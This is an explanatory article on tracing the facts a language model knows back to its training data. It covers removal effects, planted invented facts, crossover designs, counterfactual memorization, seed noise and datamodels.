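# Retraining with and without planted documents as causal ground truth for fact attribution

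## What does it mean for a document to teach a model a fact?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the words "The capital city of France is", a good model continues with "Paris". Fact tracing is the task of finding the training documents that led the model to such an answer. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the suspected documents and check whether it still gives the answer. Some researchers also add documents to the training data, each stating a fact chosen for the purpose, so that they know exactly which documents to leave out when they retrain.

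Developers train models on text in two stages. In pretraining, they start from a network with random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and have it predict missing or upcoming words across a huge body of text. Nobody marks which sentences contain facts; the network learns them because they help with prediction. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of texts, usually to fit it for a particular job. Fine-tuning takes far less compute, so much of the early work on tracing focused on it. But Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that much of a large model's knowledge seems to come from pretraining.

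So that a program can check facts, experiments usually represent each one as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital city, Paris), with a query that leaves the object blank. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, count this fact as learned if the model picks "Paris" from a list of candidates when prompted with the rest of the sentence. Chang and colleagues let the model complete the sentence freely and accept any recognised form of the name. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters (weights), got 32.4% of such queries right. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, are stricter in another way, requiring the right object to come first among the candidates under three different wordings.

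These choices matter because there is no natural point at which a model starts to "know" something. For example, it is unclear whether a model knows a fact that it asserts one time in ten. Fact recall is how well a model produces a fact. Researchers measure it as accuracy, as the probability of the right answer, or as the log-odds of that answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else).

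### Labels made from a knowledge base

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named fact tracing and built its first benchmark in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. Such a benchmark needs an answer key that lists the training documents that taught the model each fact. No such list exists for natural facts, which the model learned from text nobody planted, so they built a substitute, FTRACE-TREx, from two existing resources.

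The training examples come from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts in which each sentence is aligned with triples from a knowledge base (a database of facts). T-REx marks the position of the subject and object of every triple in a sentence, and Akyürek and colleagues blank out one or the other for the model to fill in. The test queries come from LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank queries generated from the same triples using templates. The benchmark uses "proponent" to mean a training example behind an answer, and it counts any T-REx sentence that contains a query's triple as a proponent of that query. There are 31,479 queries, with an average of 83 proponents each, counting each blanked-out version of a sentence separately.

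Next they fine-tuned mT5-base, a 580-million-parameter model from Google, on the T-REx exercises. Fine-tuning raised the share of queries with the right answer among the model's top three guesses from 24.3% to 47.4%. For the main test, they kept only what they call novel facts, where the right answer was missing from the top three before fine-tuning and ranked first after it. They reasoned that if the model could answer only after fine-tuning, it must have learned the fact during fine-tuning, most likely from the sentences that state it.

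That reasoning has two weak points. First, mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the model had already read the sentences that supposedly taught it something new. Akyürek and colleagues concede that a right answer outside the top guesses may have been "close to the surface" all along. Second, the knowledge base is matched to text by distant supervision, an old shortcut that assumes a sentence expresses a known triple if it names both the subject and the object. Such a co-mention label is wrong whenever the two names appear together for some other reason, as in Nadkarni and colleagues' example of documents that mention Paris and France without mentioning capitals. For ordinary web pages, which have no T-REx annotation, Chang and colleagues instead used a language model trained to judge whether a passage entails the fact. When they checked its labels by hand, 13% of the positive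 ones and 11% of the negative ones were wrong.

With labels in place, one can grade an attribution method, an algorithm that scores training documents by their estimated influence on an output. Scoring all 1.5 million training examples for each query was too expensive in 2022, so Akyürek and colleagues had each method sort a smaller candidate set. It holds all the labelled proponents plus about 300 distractors: 100 examples with the most words in common with the query, 100 with the same answer, and 100 random ones. A good method puts the proponents at the top. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) summarises how well it does so:

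$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of queries and $\text{rank}_q$ is the position of the highest-ranked proponent for query $q$. If the first proponent is in position 1 for one query, 4 for another and 10 for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.45. Recall@k, the other common metric, is normally the share of a query's proponents that rank in the top $k$. Chang and colleagues use the name for a more lenient measure, the share of facts with at least one supporting text in the top ten. Both metrics evaluate a search through documents and are unrelated to fact recall, which concerns the model's answers.

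BM25, a standard search formula, scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for length, and it never consults the model. A gradient-based attribution method does consult it: it computes how training on the document would shift the model's weights, and scores the document by how far that shift would also make the answer more likely. In the best-known version, influence functions, the score is

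$$\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error (its loss), $z$ the document, $q$ the query with its answer, and $H$ a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Up to a sign convention, it is meant to approximate what would happen if one removed $z$ and retrained.

BM25 did best on the novel facts, with an MRR of 0.78, against at most 0.62 for TracIn, a simpler gradient-based method that leaves out $H$. The size of the candidate set also mattered a great deal. Chang and colleagues tested another gradient-based method, TRAK, and its MRR fell from 0.40 with 300 distractors to 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million T-REx sentences.

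Oddly, a formula with no access to the model scores best at finding where the model learned something. This may be because gradient-based methods are poor, or because the answer key tests a different skill from the one fact tracing is supposed to need.

### Supporting an answer and causing it

The terms for the second reading come from Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative attribution names sources that support an output because they contain it word for word, paraphrase it or entail it. These sources need not be in the training data, and they would equally support the same answer from a different model. A contributive attribution names training documents that led a particular model to its output, based on a comparison with a model trained without those documents.

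Researchers must also choose what counts as a change in the output. They can compare the loss on the original answer or check whether the new answer has the same meaning. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model retrained without a document answers "3,475,000 meters", removing the document did not change the content of the answer. An answer of "At least 3,000 kilometers" would show that it did.

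An invented example shows the difference between support and cause. Suppose the composer Maren Oskild was born in Tarvik, and forty websites carry the same encyclopedia entry that says so. A concert programme also mentions her birthplace. The programme supports the answer "Tarvik", and any co-mention label will make it a proponent. But a model retrained without the programme will almost certainly still answer "Tarvik", because the forty copies are still in the training data.

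The training data might instead lack the encyclopedia entry and the programme, but contain a memoir that says Oskild was born on Harbour Row and a town guide that places Harbour Row in Tarvik. Neither text states that she was born in Tarvik, but a model that has learned both may still produce that fact, and may lose it if either text is removed. The data might also include a newspaper review of a concert that Oskild conducted in Tarvik. The review gets a co-mention label because it names her and the town, though it doesn't say where she was born. It may still have made the model more likely to answer "Tarvik" by association, but we can't tell whether it did by reading the review.

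The literature has several real cases. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that T-REx would mostly miss a sentence saying Barack Obama was born in Honolulu as a source for the fact that he was born in Hawaii. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model might learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a sentence about Bulgarians that has the right grammar but doesn't mention Korea. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten sentences that one influence-function method ranked highest for each fact in a model trained on Wikipedia. About 66% named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. These results are suggestive rather than conclusive, because the ranking is itself an estimate and sentences that name one entity are much more common to begin with than sentences that name both.

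So the labels in FTRACE-TREx identify corroborative sources, while the methods under test try to find contributive ones. Worledge and colleagues describe the benchmark in nearly those terms. The mismatch matters because the two kinds of source often seem to differ. When Park and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without the labelled proponents, the model still answered most of the queries.

### The removal effect

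To say that documents caused an answer, one needs the comparison that the corroborative label skips. Let $D$ be the training data and $S$ the documents under suspicion. Train the model on $D$, train it again from the same starting point on $D$ without $S$, and compare fact recall. The removal effect of $S$ is the average difference:

$$\text{removal effect}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[R(M_{D,\,r})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[R(M_{D \setminus S,\,r})\big]$$

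$M_{D,r}$ is the model trained on $D$ with seed $r$. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. $R$ is fact recall on the query, and $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over seeds. If models give "Tarvik" an average probability of 0.70 after training on everything and 0.45 after training without the memoir, the memoir's removal effect is 0.25.

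The averaging is needed because two training runs on identical data produce different models, and the influence of one document can easily be smaller than the difference between them. A control run, retrained with nothing removed, shows how large that difference is.

The formula follows a measure that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* to separate text that a model has memorised from text that it would predict well anyway. The measure compares models that were trained on a document with models that were not. For each dataset, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents, and then grouped the models by whether they had seen a given document, so they did not have to retrain separately for every document. Widely duplicated text scored low because, as with the concert programme, removing one copy changes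 little. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested a model's predictions of the document itself, but they also extended the measure to its predictions of other texts, and a fact query is one such text.

A removal effect means less than the word "cause" may suggest. Nadkarni and colleagues stress that training data can have a causal effect on a behaviour without being its only cause, so removing the data need not eliminate the behaviour. The effect can even be negative. Sindlinger and colleagues found that their model got some facts right only after they had filtered out text about other facts. Their explanation is that, with "Warsaw" gone, it no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. A removal effect also measures only the result of removal. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn against applying it to other changes,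 such as giving a document more weight or replacing the whole data mixture, because each involves a different comparison and can have a different result.

### Why plant a document?

The hard part of the formula is constructing $D \setminus S$. To know how a model does without any source for a natural fact, a researcher has to find every document that might teach it, including those that use another name for the subject and those, like the memoir and the town guide, that help only in combination. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence in which both entities appear, under any alias they could resolve, and then also the sentences that name only one of them. They had to exempt entities with 30,000 or more mentions, such as France, because deleting every mention would have removed a large share of the corpus and changed its character. Even so, they acknowledge that some forms of the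 names slipped through.

To plant a fact, the experimenter invents a person, Maren Oskild, writes the documents that mention her birthplace, and keeps a list of them. The original corpus is then the "without" case, and the corpus plus the planted documents is the "with" case. The experimenter doesn't have to search the corpus for documents that mention her, or risk missing one that uses an alias. Akyürek and colleagues used made-up entities in a companion benchmark, FTRACE-Synth, to keep the model's earlier knowledge from affecting the labels.

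The drawback is that a planted fact is isolated. The invented facts in FTRACE-Synth are deliberately unconnected to anything else in the model's training data, so the model can't infer them indirectly. Natural facts come with related ones, such as the street in the memoir, and a planted fact will reproduce that kind of teaching only if the experimenter plants related facts too.

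## How is a model trained with and without planted documents?

Most of the work in a planting experiment is ensuring that the models trained with and without the planted documents differ in no other way, and distinguishing the documents' effect from normal variation between training runs.

### Writing the facts and checking that they are new

The experimenter starts with a list of triples. *The Future of Facts* (2026) builds them from invented names with no obvious tie to anything real, such as (Hoibalbali, CureOfDisease, Blue Striped Axzazari). It uses only facts that need no chain of reasoning, so that a wrong answer points to a failure of recall. Listing the subjects and answers separately and pairing them at random also helps. Otherwise "Maren Oskild" may sound like someone from Tarvik, and a model could guess her birthplace without having read about her.

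*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, plants false facts rather than facts about invented things. It picks 20 entities that are correct answers in a set of factual questions, then replaces each with one fixed alternative in half of that entity's training examples. A model that gives the replacement as its answer very probably learned it from the altered examples. But the other half still contain the true answer, which the model may also have learned in pretraining, so this design measures how well a model learns a planted fact when it is also trained on the true one.

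Next, the experimenter searches the base corpus for the invented names. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this before training any models. Their invented subject, Gizmo Harrington, appeared nowhere in 2.5 billion tokens of training text, while Jimmie Nicol, the real subject they used for comparison, appeared four times. If training starts from random weights, a thorough search is enough. If it starts from a pretrained model, whose own training data may not be public, the experimenter must also run the queries on that model to confirm that the planned answers do no better than chance. Checking the probability of the answer is safer than checking only the top guess.

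The experimenter then assigns facts to runs at random. If they chose by hand, one run might get the shorter names or the more memorable towns, and that could explain any difference in recall. Keeping some facts out of every run also lets the experimenter measure how often a model guesses right.

### Copies, paraphrases and queries

Speck and Shepard tested the effect of planting a single copy of a passage. They trained 32 GPT-2 models (124 million parameters, a 2019 design from OpenAI) from scratch, and in 24 of them they replaced one row of text at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage, which was about either Harrington or Nicol in 16 of those runs and made of random characters in the other eight. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a given passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other one, by 0.039 nats for Harrington and 0.044 for Nicol.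 A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of 0.039 nats means that each token of the passage became about 4% more probable. The difference had the same direction in all eight seeds, but Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it by the end of training.

So a single early copy may leave no measurable trace in the finished model, and an experimenter who wants the model to know a fact at the end will usually have to repeat it and spread the copies through training. Repeating the same sentence doesn't work very well, though. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that taught 20 invented facts one after another to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the earlier 19 if it had learned each from varied examples, and 2.9% if it had learned from repeated statements.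 The gap may be smaller when planted documents are mixed into a large corpus, because this experiment fine-tuned on one fact at a time, which lets later facts overwrite earlier ones, but it's still a good reason to write paraphrases. Every fact should have the same number of copies, unless the experiment is testing the effect of that number, in which case the random draw should set it as well.

The queries should be worded differently from the documents. A model that has read "Maren Oskild was born in Tarvik" fifty times can finish that sentence by rote, so finishing it is little evidence that the model can use the fact. *The Future of Facts* trains only on paraphrased statements and tests with questions and requests to confirm or reject a proposed answer, neither of which appears in training.

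A model can learn a fact and still fail to recall it when the prompt uses unfamiliar wording. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 invented capitals only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), and another saw the same capitals in five forms, including questions and lines such as "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies got identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all as statements. Both could then complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts. But when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in training, the statement-only copy got 0.0% right and the five-form copy got 97.7%, averaged over eight seeds. The statement-only copy stayed at zero even with four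 times as much second-stage training.

The same model can therefore score 99% or 0% on the same facts, depending on the prompt. Often the difference comes from the prompt's last few words. In a version of the experiment with five kinds of fact, changing the end of the list prompt from a colon to "is" raised the statement-only copy's score on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. An experimenter who used only the list prompt would conclude that the documents had taught the model nothing. It's better to query each fact in several wordings and report the removal effect for each wording, because an average would hide the differences between them.

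### What should fill the gap?

Deleting a document also changes how the model trains on the remaining documents. Training programs usually join documents end to end and cut the result into rows of fixed length, so a deletion moves every later document to a new position, and often into a different batch (the group of rows that the model processes before each update of its weights). The run also gets shorter, so the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and normally falls on a schedule, is slightly different when the model reaches any given later document. If the two runs differ in recall, the experimenter can't tell how much of the difference comes from the missing document and how much from these other changes.

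Replacing the planted document with filler of the same token length keeps the total token count, number of steps and data order unchanged, so the runs differ only in the text at that position.

Removing one document among millions barely shortens training, but removing a large set shortens it much more. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, measured the influence of whole datasets by retraining without each one in turn. They point out that plain deletion exaggerates the influence of large datasets, because the model also gets much less training. So they trained every model for the same number of steps and drew the extra text from the remaining datasets.

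Speck and Shepard's results suggest that ordinary text from the corpus may not be a close enough filler. Their uninjected models, called twins, kept the ordinary row that the injected models lost. At the end of training, one group of injected models differed from its twins by 0.052 nats on a passage it had not been trained on. Speck and Shepard attributed this to drift shared by all the injected runs, and they avoided it by comparing injected models with each other. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is only suggestive, but it favours replacing a planted document with one of the same length and style about a different planted fact.

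### Removing, reweighting and replacing

An experimenter can do three different things to a document, and Matlin and colleagues write each as its own comparison. Let $f$ be any measure of the finished model, such as fact recall, and $\theta$ the weights after normal training:

$$\text{remove: } f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta) \qquad \text{reweight: } \left.\frac{\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)}{\partial \varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} \qquad \text{replace: } f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_{w})$$

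Here $\theta_{-z}$ are the weights after training without document $z$, $\theta_\varepsilon$ are the weights after training with $z$ counted $1+\varepsilon$ times, and $w$ and $w'$ are the old and new data mixtures. The expression for removal is the negative of the removal effect, before averaging over seeds.

Removing, reweighting and paraphrasing the same documents can have very different effects on recall. Suppose ten identical documents state Oskild's birthplace, and five would have been enough for the model to recall it every time. Removing all ten lowers recall from 100% to about zero. Giving them slightly more weight has no effect, because recall is already 100%. Replacing them with ten paraphrases might leave recall unchanged on the original wording but raise it on wordings that the model couldn't handle before.

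This matters for attribution methods because many of them compute the reweighting derivative and then extrapolate to removal. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes this extrapolation as measuring the slope when a document's weight starts to fall, then assuming the slope stays constant until the weight reaches zero. For the ten documents about Oskild, the initial slope is flat, so the estimated effect of removing them would be close to zero. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) uses cases where reweighting and removal give different results to argue more generally for deciding what one wants to know before choosing an estimation method.

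Swapping a document for filler is a replacement, so it measures the effect of removing the document only to the extent that the filler has no bearing on the fact.

### A crossover

If the best filler is a document about another planted fact, each run can serve as the other's control. Suppose an experimenter invents 200 composers with birthplaces, draws 100 of them at random, and plants those in run A. The other 100 go into run B, in the same positions and with the same number of tokens. After training, both models answer queries about all 200. The results might look like this:

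| | Recall in run A | Recall in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts planted in A | 62% | 4% |
| Facts planted in B | 5% | 59% |

For the facts planted in A, the effect of planting is 62 − 4 = 58 percentage points. For the facts planted in B, it is 59 − 5 = 54 points. Each comparison uses the same facts in both models, so it doesn't matter if one set is easier to learn. Averaging the two effects, which gives 56 points, also cancels any general difference in recall between the models. For example, if A has a 2-point advantage on all facts, that adds 2 points to the first effect and subtracts 2 from the second.

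The design relies on run B learning nothing about A's facts from its own planted documents, and that can easily fail. If the experimenter used only five towns, for example, run B would learn from its own 100 composers that composers come from one of these towns, and it would guess about 20% of A's facts correctly. If A's documents really teach 60% of their facts, run A scores 68% (the 60% it knows, plus a fifth of the rest by guessing). The measured effect is then 48 points instead of 60. Using a large set of possible answers fixes most of this problem. A third run with no planted documents would reveal it, because that run would score lower than B on A's facts.

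Planted documents can also teach the model how to respond to the query, which is harder to notice. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the earlier training that raised recall on the list prompt from 0.0% to 97.7% contained none of the facts in the test. Earlier training on currencies raised it to 90.0%, and training on capitals with deliberately wrong answers raised it to 63.9%. If some of the documents in runs A and B contain questions or key-value lines, both models learn the pattern. Recall of unplanted facts still stays near zero, so the crossover looks clean, but the 58-point effect depends on the documents about other facts as well as on each fact's own documents. Someone who planted documents about only one composer, in plain statements, might find no effect on the same query.

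The figure of 58 is correct, but it measures only how much a fact's documents add when the training data already contain many others like them. To find out whether the result holds more widely, the experimenter can plant a few facts on their own in a further run, or give the two runs documents in different styles.

### Counterfactual memorization

A crossover puts every document in one run out of two. With more runs, one can put every document in a random selection of them. Feldman and Zhang used this approach on image classifiers in 2020, and a year later Zhang and colleagues adapted it to language models as counterfactual memorization. The score of a document $x$ is

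$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ the model that results from training on it, and $M$ a measure of how well the model predicts $x$. In practice, averages over the models that saw $x$ and the models that didn't take the place of the two expectations. To measure the influence of $x$ on some other text $x'$, one keeps the same two groups and scores the models on $x'$.

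Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each dataset, each with about 112 million parameters. A dataset held about 2.1 million documents, and each model made 60 passes over its random quarter, so a typical document was present for about 100 models and absent for about 300. $M$ was the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly. In a collection of news articles, a report entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that weren't. A news story about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, and templated stock-market notices scored about 0.04. For 85% of the articles, the score never rose above 0.2 during training. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39).

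Influence on other texts was smaller. The strongest pairs were nearly identical articles, such as two copies of one article under different versions of its web address, with an influence of 0.38. Two sites' versions of an agency report about Pope Benedict scored 0.12, and Zhang and colleagues could see no relation between texts that scored below 0.02. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to trace a natural fact to one document, but the models were small even for their time, and Zhang and colleagues expected larger ones to show more influence between texts that share meaning but not wording.

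Training on subsets also changes what the score measures. A removal effect compares the full data with the full data minus one document, while here both sides of the comparison are missing three quarters of the corpus. If a document has four near-duplicates, all four remain in the full data after it is removed. In a random quarter, all four are absent about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), and in those runs the document is the only source. Its score will therefore tend to be higher than its removal effect in the full data.

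Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models*, stayed closer to literal removal. For each of 50 Wikipedia passages, they retrained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 without that passage, which took 50 extra runs per seed. Each passage ended in a name such as "United States of America", and they left the name in place wherever it followed other words. The model could still learn the name from the rest of the text, so their score applies to one particular passage.

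### Why one pair of runs misleads

Two training runs on the same data produce identical models if the seed fixes the initial weights and the data order, and the hardware gives exactly repeatable results. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the weights of paired models matched bit for bit up to the step before the swap, even across two machines. Any later difference between the pair must therefore come from the one swapped row.

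A difference between paired runs needn't come from the content of the swapped row. Ten steps after the swap, the training losses of paired runs differed by about 0.00007. Within a hundred steps, the difference had grown to about 0.01. By the end, the distance between the weights of an injected model and its twin was 44% of the distance between those of two models with different seeds. Swapping in random keyboard characters moved the weights about as far as swapping in fluent English. Training amplifies any small disturbance, and with a different seed it would amplify the same disturbance in a different direction. So the swap can cause a change in fact recall in one pair of runs that would vanish or reverse with another seed.

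*MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes a document's effect on a specific trained model from its average effect on models trained the same way. The effect on a specific model can be determined exactly if all the random choices are fixed, and somebody investigating a strange answer from a deployed model may well want to know it. A claim that a document teaches a fact is normally about the average effect, which requires training with many seeds to measure.

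Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of a single training example can be distinguished from chance. They trained image classifiers on sets small enough (150 handwritten digits or 500 small photographs) that they could leave out each image in turn and retrain from ten different starting points. They then calculated a p-value for the effect of each training image on each test image. The average was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. (Pure noise should average 0.5 on a well-calibrated test, so a test that averages 0.692 must be a rough one, but the typical pair clearly shows little sign of an effect.) A small number of pairs did show a consistent effect, and they recommend relying on attribution only for pairs like these.

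Most of the noise came from the initial weights. When all runs began from the same weights and only the batches varied, the average p-value for the digits fell from 0.331 to 0.025. This is encouraging for planting experiments that fine-tune a single pretrained model, since all their runs share a starting point. Larger models were noisier, and a vision transformer (an image model built like a language model) averaged 0.786 in the same test. These figures may not apply directly to language models. One image among 500 is also a much weaker intervention than twenty documents about a composer the model can't learn about any other way.

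The removal effect is a difference between averages, so it can miss a change in how spread out the outcomes are. Suppose that with the memoir in the training data, every run gives "Tarvik" a probability of 0.5. Without it, half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The removal effect is zero, yet the memoir matters, because without it the model's answer depends on the seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. One can compare the variances as well as the means, or compute the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes of one group would have to move, on average, to match those of the other. In the memoir example every outcome has to move by 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions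 far more scattered.

They also defend leave-one-out retraining against the charge that it's useless as a standard for attribution methods. They argue that removing one example from a large dataset does shift the distribution of outcomes, but so slightly that detecting the shift takes a great many runs.

### How many runs are enough?

The standard formula for comparing two averages gives an idea. Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a change of $\delta$ = 0.5 in the log-probability of the right answer, which would take a probability of 0.30 to 0.49. From seed to seed, the log-probability varies with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.8. The experimenter accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The number of runs in each arm (with the documents and without) is then

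$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.64}{0.25} \approx 40.2$$

or 41 after rounding up, which makes 82 runs in total. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Pairing can reduce this a lot. If each run with the documents has a partner with the same seed, and the two scores correlate at $\rho$, part of the variation cancels in the difference, and the number of pairs is the same expression multiplied by $(1-\rho)$. With $\rho$ = 0.6 that gives 16.1, so 17 pairs, or 34 runs. (Using a t-test, as one should with so few runs, adds about one run per arm in the unpaired design and about two pairs in the paired one.)

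Partners may not correlate at 0.6. Speck and Shepard measured the loss barrier, the largest rise in prediction error along a straight line between the weights of two models. The correlation between partners with the same seed was close to zero, so pairing saved them almost nothing. With $\rho$ = 0, the formula gives 41 pairs, the same 82 runs as before. Partners probably start out almost perfectly correlated and become less so as training amplifies the difference between them. If so, pairing would help most in short fine-tuning runs and least in long pretraining. A few pilot pairs would show how strongly partners correlate in a given setup.

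The formula can also be solved for the smallest effect that a given number of runs would probably detect. Any report of "no effect" needs this figure. With eight seeds, Speck and Shepard could have detected a difference of 0.025 nats on the Harrington passage at the end of training. The effect had been 0.039 nats soon after the model trained on the passage, so it must have shrunk. For the Nicol passage, the smallest detectable difference was 0.079 nats and the early effect was only 0.044, so that effect could have persisted in full undetected.

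The number of runs needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. Detecting a change of 2 instead of 0.5 takes a sixteenth as many runs, or about three per arm. In the crossover, planting raised recall from 4% to 62%, a change too large for any plausible amount of seed noise to obscure. Much of the appeal of planted facts is that the experimenter can choose a dose large enough to produce a detectable effect.

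A run with 100 planted facts isn't equivalent to 100 runs, though, because all its facts share one seed. If that seed happens to produce a model with poor recall, the results for all the facts will be lower. Suppose that of the variance of 0.64 in the example, 0.09 is common to all the facts in a run and 0.55 is specific to each fact. Averaging over 100 facts reduces the second part to 0.0055 but doesn't change the first. The formula then gives 6 runs per arm instead of 41, and adding more facts could not reduce the number below 5.6.

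Extra seeds can't make up for too few facts either. Speck and Shepard had one invented passage and one real one, and they acknowledge that even with a thousand seeds they would only have learned more about those two passages. Because pairing had helped so little, they calculated that another pair of passages would take no more compute than another seed, and concluded that they would rather use the compute on more passages.

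## How is credit divided when several documents state the same fact?

Suppose an experimenter plants three paraphrases of the statement that Maren Oskild was born in Tarvik, and any one of them is enough to teach the model the fact. Average recall is 0.90 if the training data contain at least one of the three, and 0.05 if they contain none.

Suppose three documents state the same fact, and the model's recall of it is 0.90 when at least one of them is in the training data and 0.05 when none are. Leave-one-out retraining removes one document at a time, so it measures an effect of 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 for each. Removing any two together also has no effect, but removing all three lowers recall by 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Someone who tested the documents only one at a time would conclude that none of them taught the model the fact, although together they account for the entire 0.85 difference in recall.

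The opposite error occurs when documents reveal a fact only in combination, as the memoir and the town guide do for Oskild's birthplace. Recall might be 0.90 with both documents and 0.05 if either or both are missing. Each document then has a removal effect of 0.85, and the two effects add up to 1.70, twice what the pair contributes.

A removal effect of zero is therefore ambiguous. The document may be irrelevant, or it may be redundant, which is a serious possibility because near-duplicates are common in web text. Removing the whole group of documents that state the fact resolves the ambiguity, but only if one knows which documents belong to the group. It also yields one number for the group and doesn't divide the credit among its members. To divide the credit among three documents, one could train a model on each of the eight possible subsets and compare the results, but 30 documents have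 over a billion subsets, so one has to sample.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, proposed treating the whole process of training and testing as a function of which examples are in the training data, and fitting a much simpler function to it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, such as half.
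2. Train a model on each subset.
3. Record each model's output on the query.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which documents were in the subset.

Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if subset $j$ contains document $i$ and 0 if not, and let $y_j$ be the output of the model trained on subset $j$. The regression finds the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(y_j - \theta_0 - \sum_i \theta_i z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

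The last term is a penalty that pushes the coefficients of irrelevant documents to zero. It matters a lot when the training data contain many thousands of examples. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted without the penalty to hundreds of thousands of image classifiers predicted worse than datamodels fitted with it to 10,000.

If we ignore the penalty and assume that each of the three paraphrases is in a subset half the time, independently of the others, a paraphrase's coefficient is the average recall with it minus the average recall without it, the same comparison as in counterfactual memorization. (Fixed-size subsets make the inclusions slightly dependent, but the difference is negligible in a large corpus.) Recall is always 0.90 when the paraphrase is included. When it is left out, the other two are both missing a quarter of the time, so average recall is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25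 × 0.05 = 0.6875, and the coefficient is 0.90 − 0.6875 = 0.2125.

The fitted line does badly at both ends:

| Paraphrases present | Real recall | Recall on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.6875 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.1125 |

A recall of 1.11 is impossible, and 0.475 is far too high for a model trained without any documents about Oskild. These errors arise because a linear datamodel adds the same amount for a document whatever else is present, while in this example the first paraphrase adds 0.85 to recall and later ones add nothing. More data would not help, since this is already the best linear fit to all eight subsets. It predicts that removing one of the three paraphrases lowers recall by 0.2125, when recall doesn't change, and that removing all three lowers it by 0.6375, when it falls by 0.85.

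Given this, linear datamodels did surprisingly well on images. Ilyas and colleagues fitted them to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, and their predictions for new random subsets correlated with the real outputs at over 0.99. That figure pools all the test photographs, so it partly reflects that some photographs are easier than others, but the relationship was also strong for individual photographs. The datamodels also predicted the effects of removing chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 training images, with a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and real effects.

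They also used the coefficients to choose groups of training images to remove. For each of 300 test photographs, they ranked the training images by coefficient and retrained without the top ones. They estimated that for about half of the photographs, removing 250 or fewer training images would make the classifier wrong on average. Retraining confirmed that removing the images chosen for each photograph was enough to cause the error in over 90% of the 300 cases. The safest way to use a datamodel seems to be to choose a group by its coefficients, then measure the group's effect by removing it and retraining.

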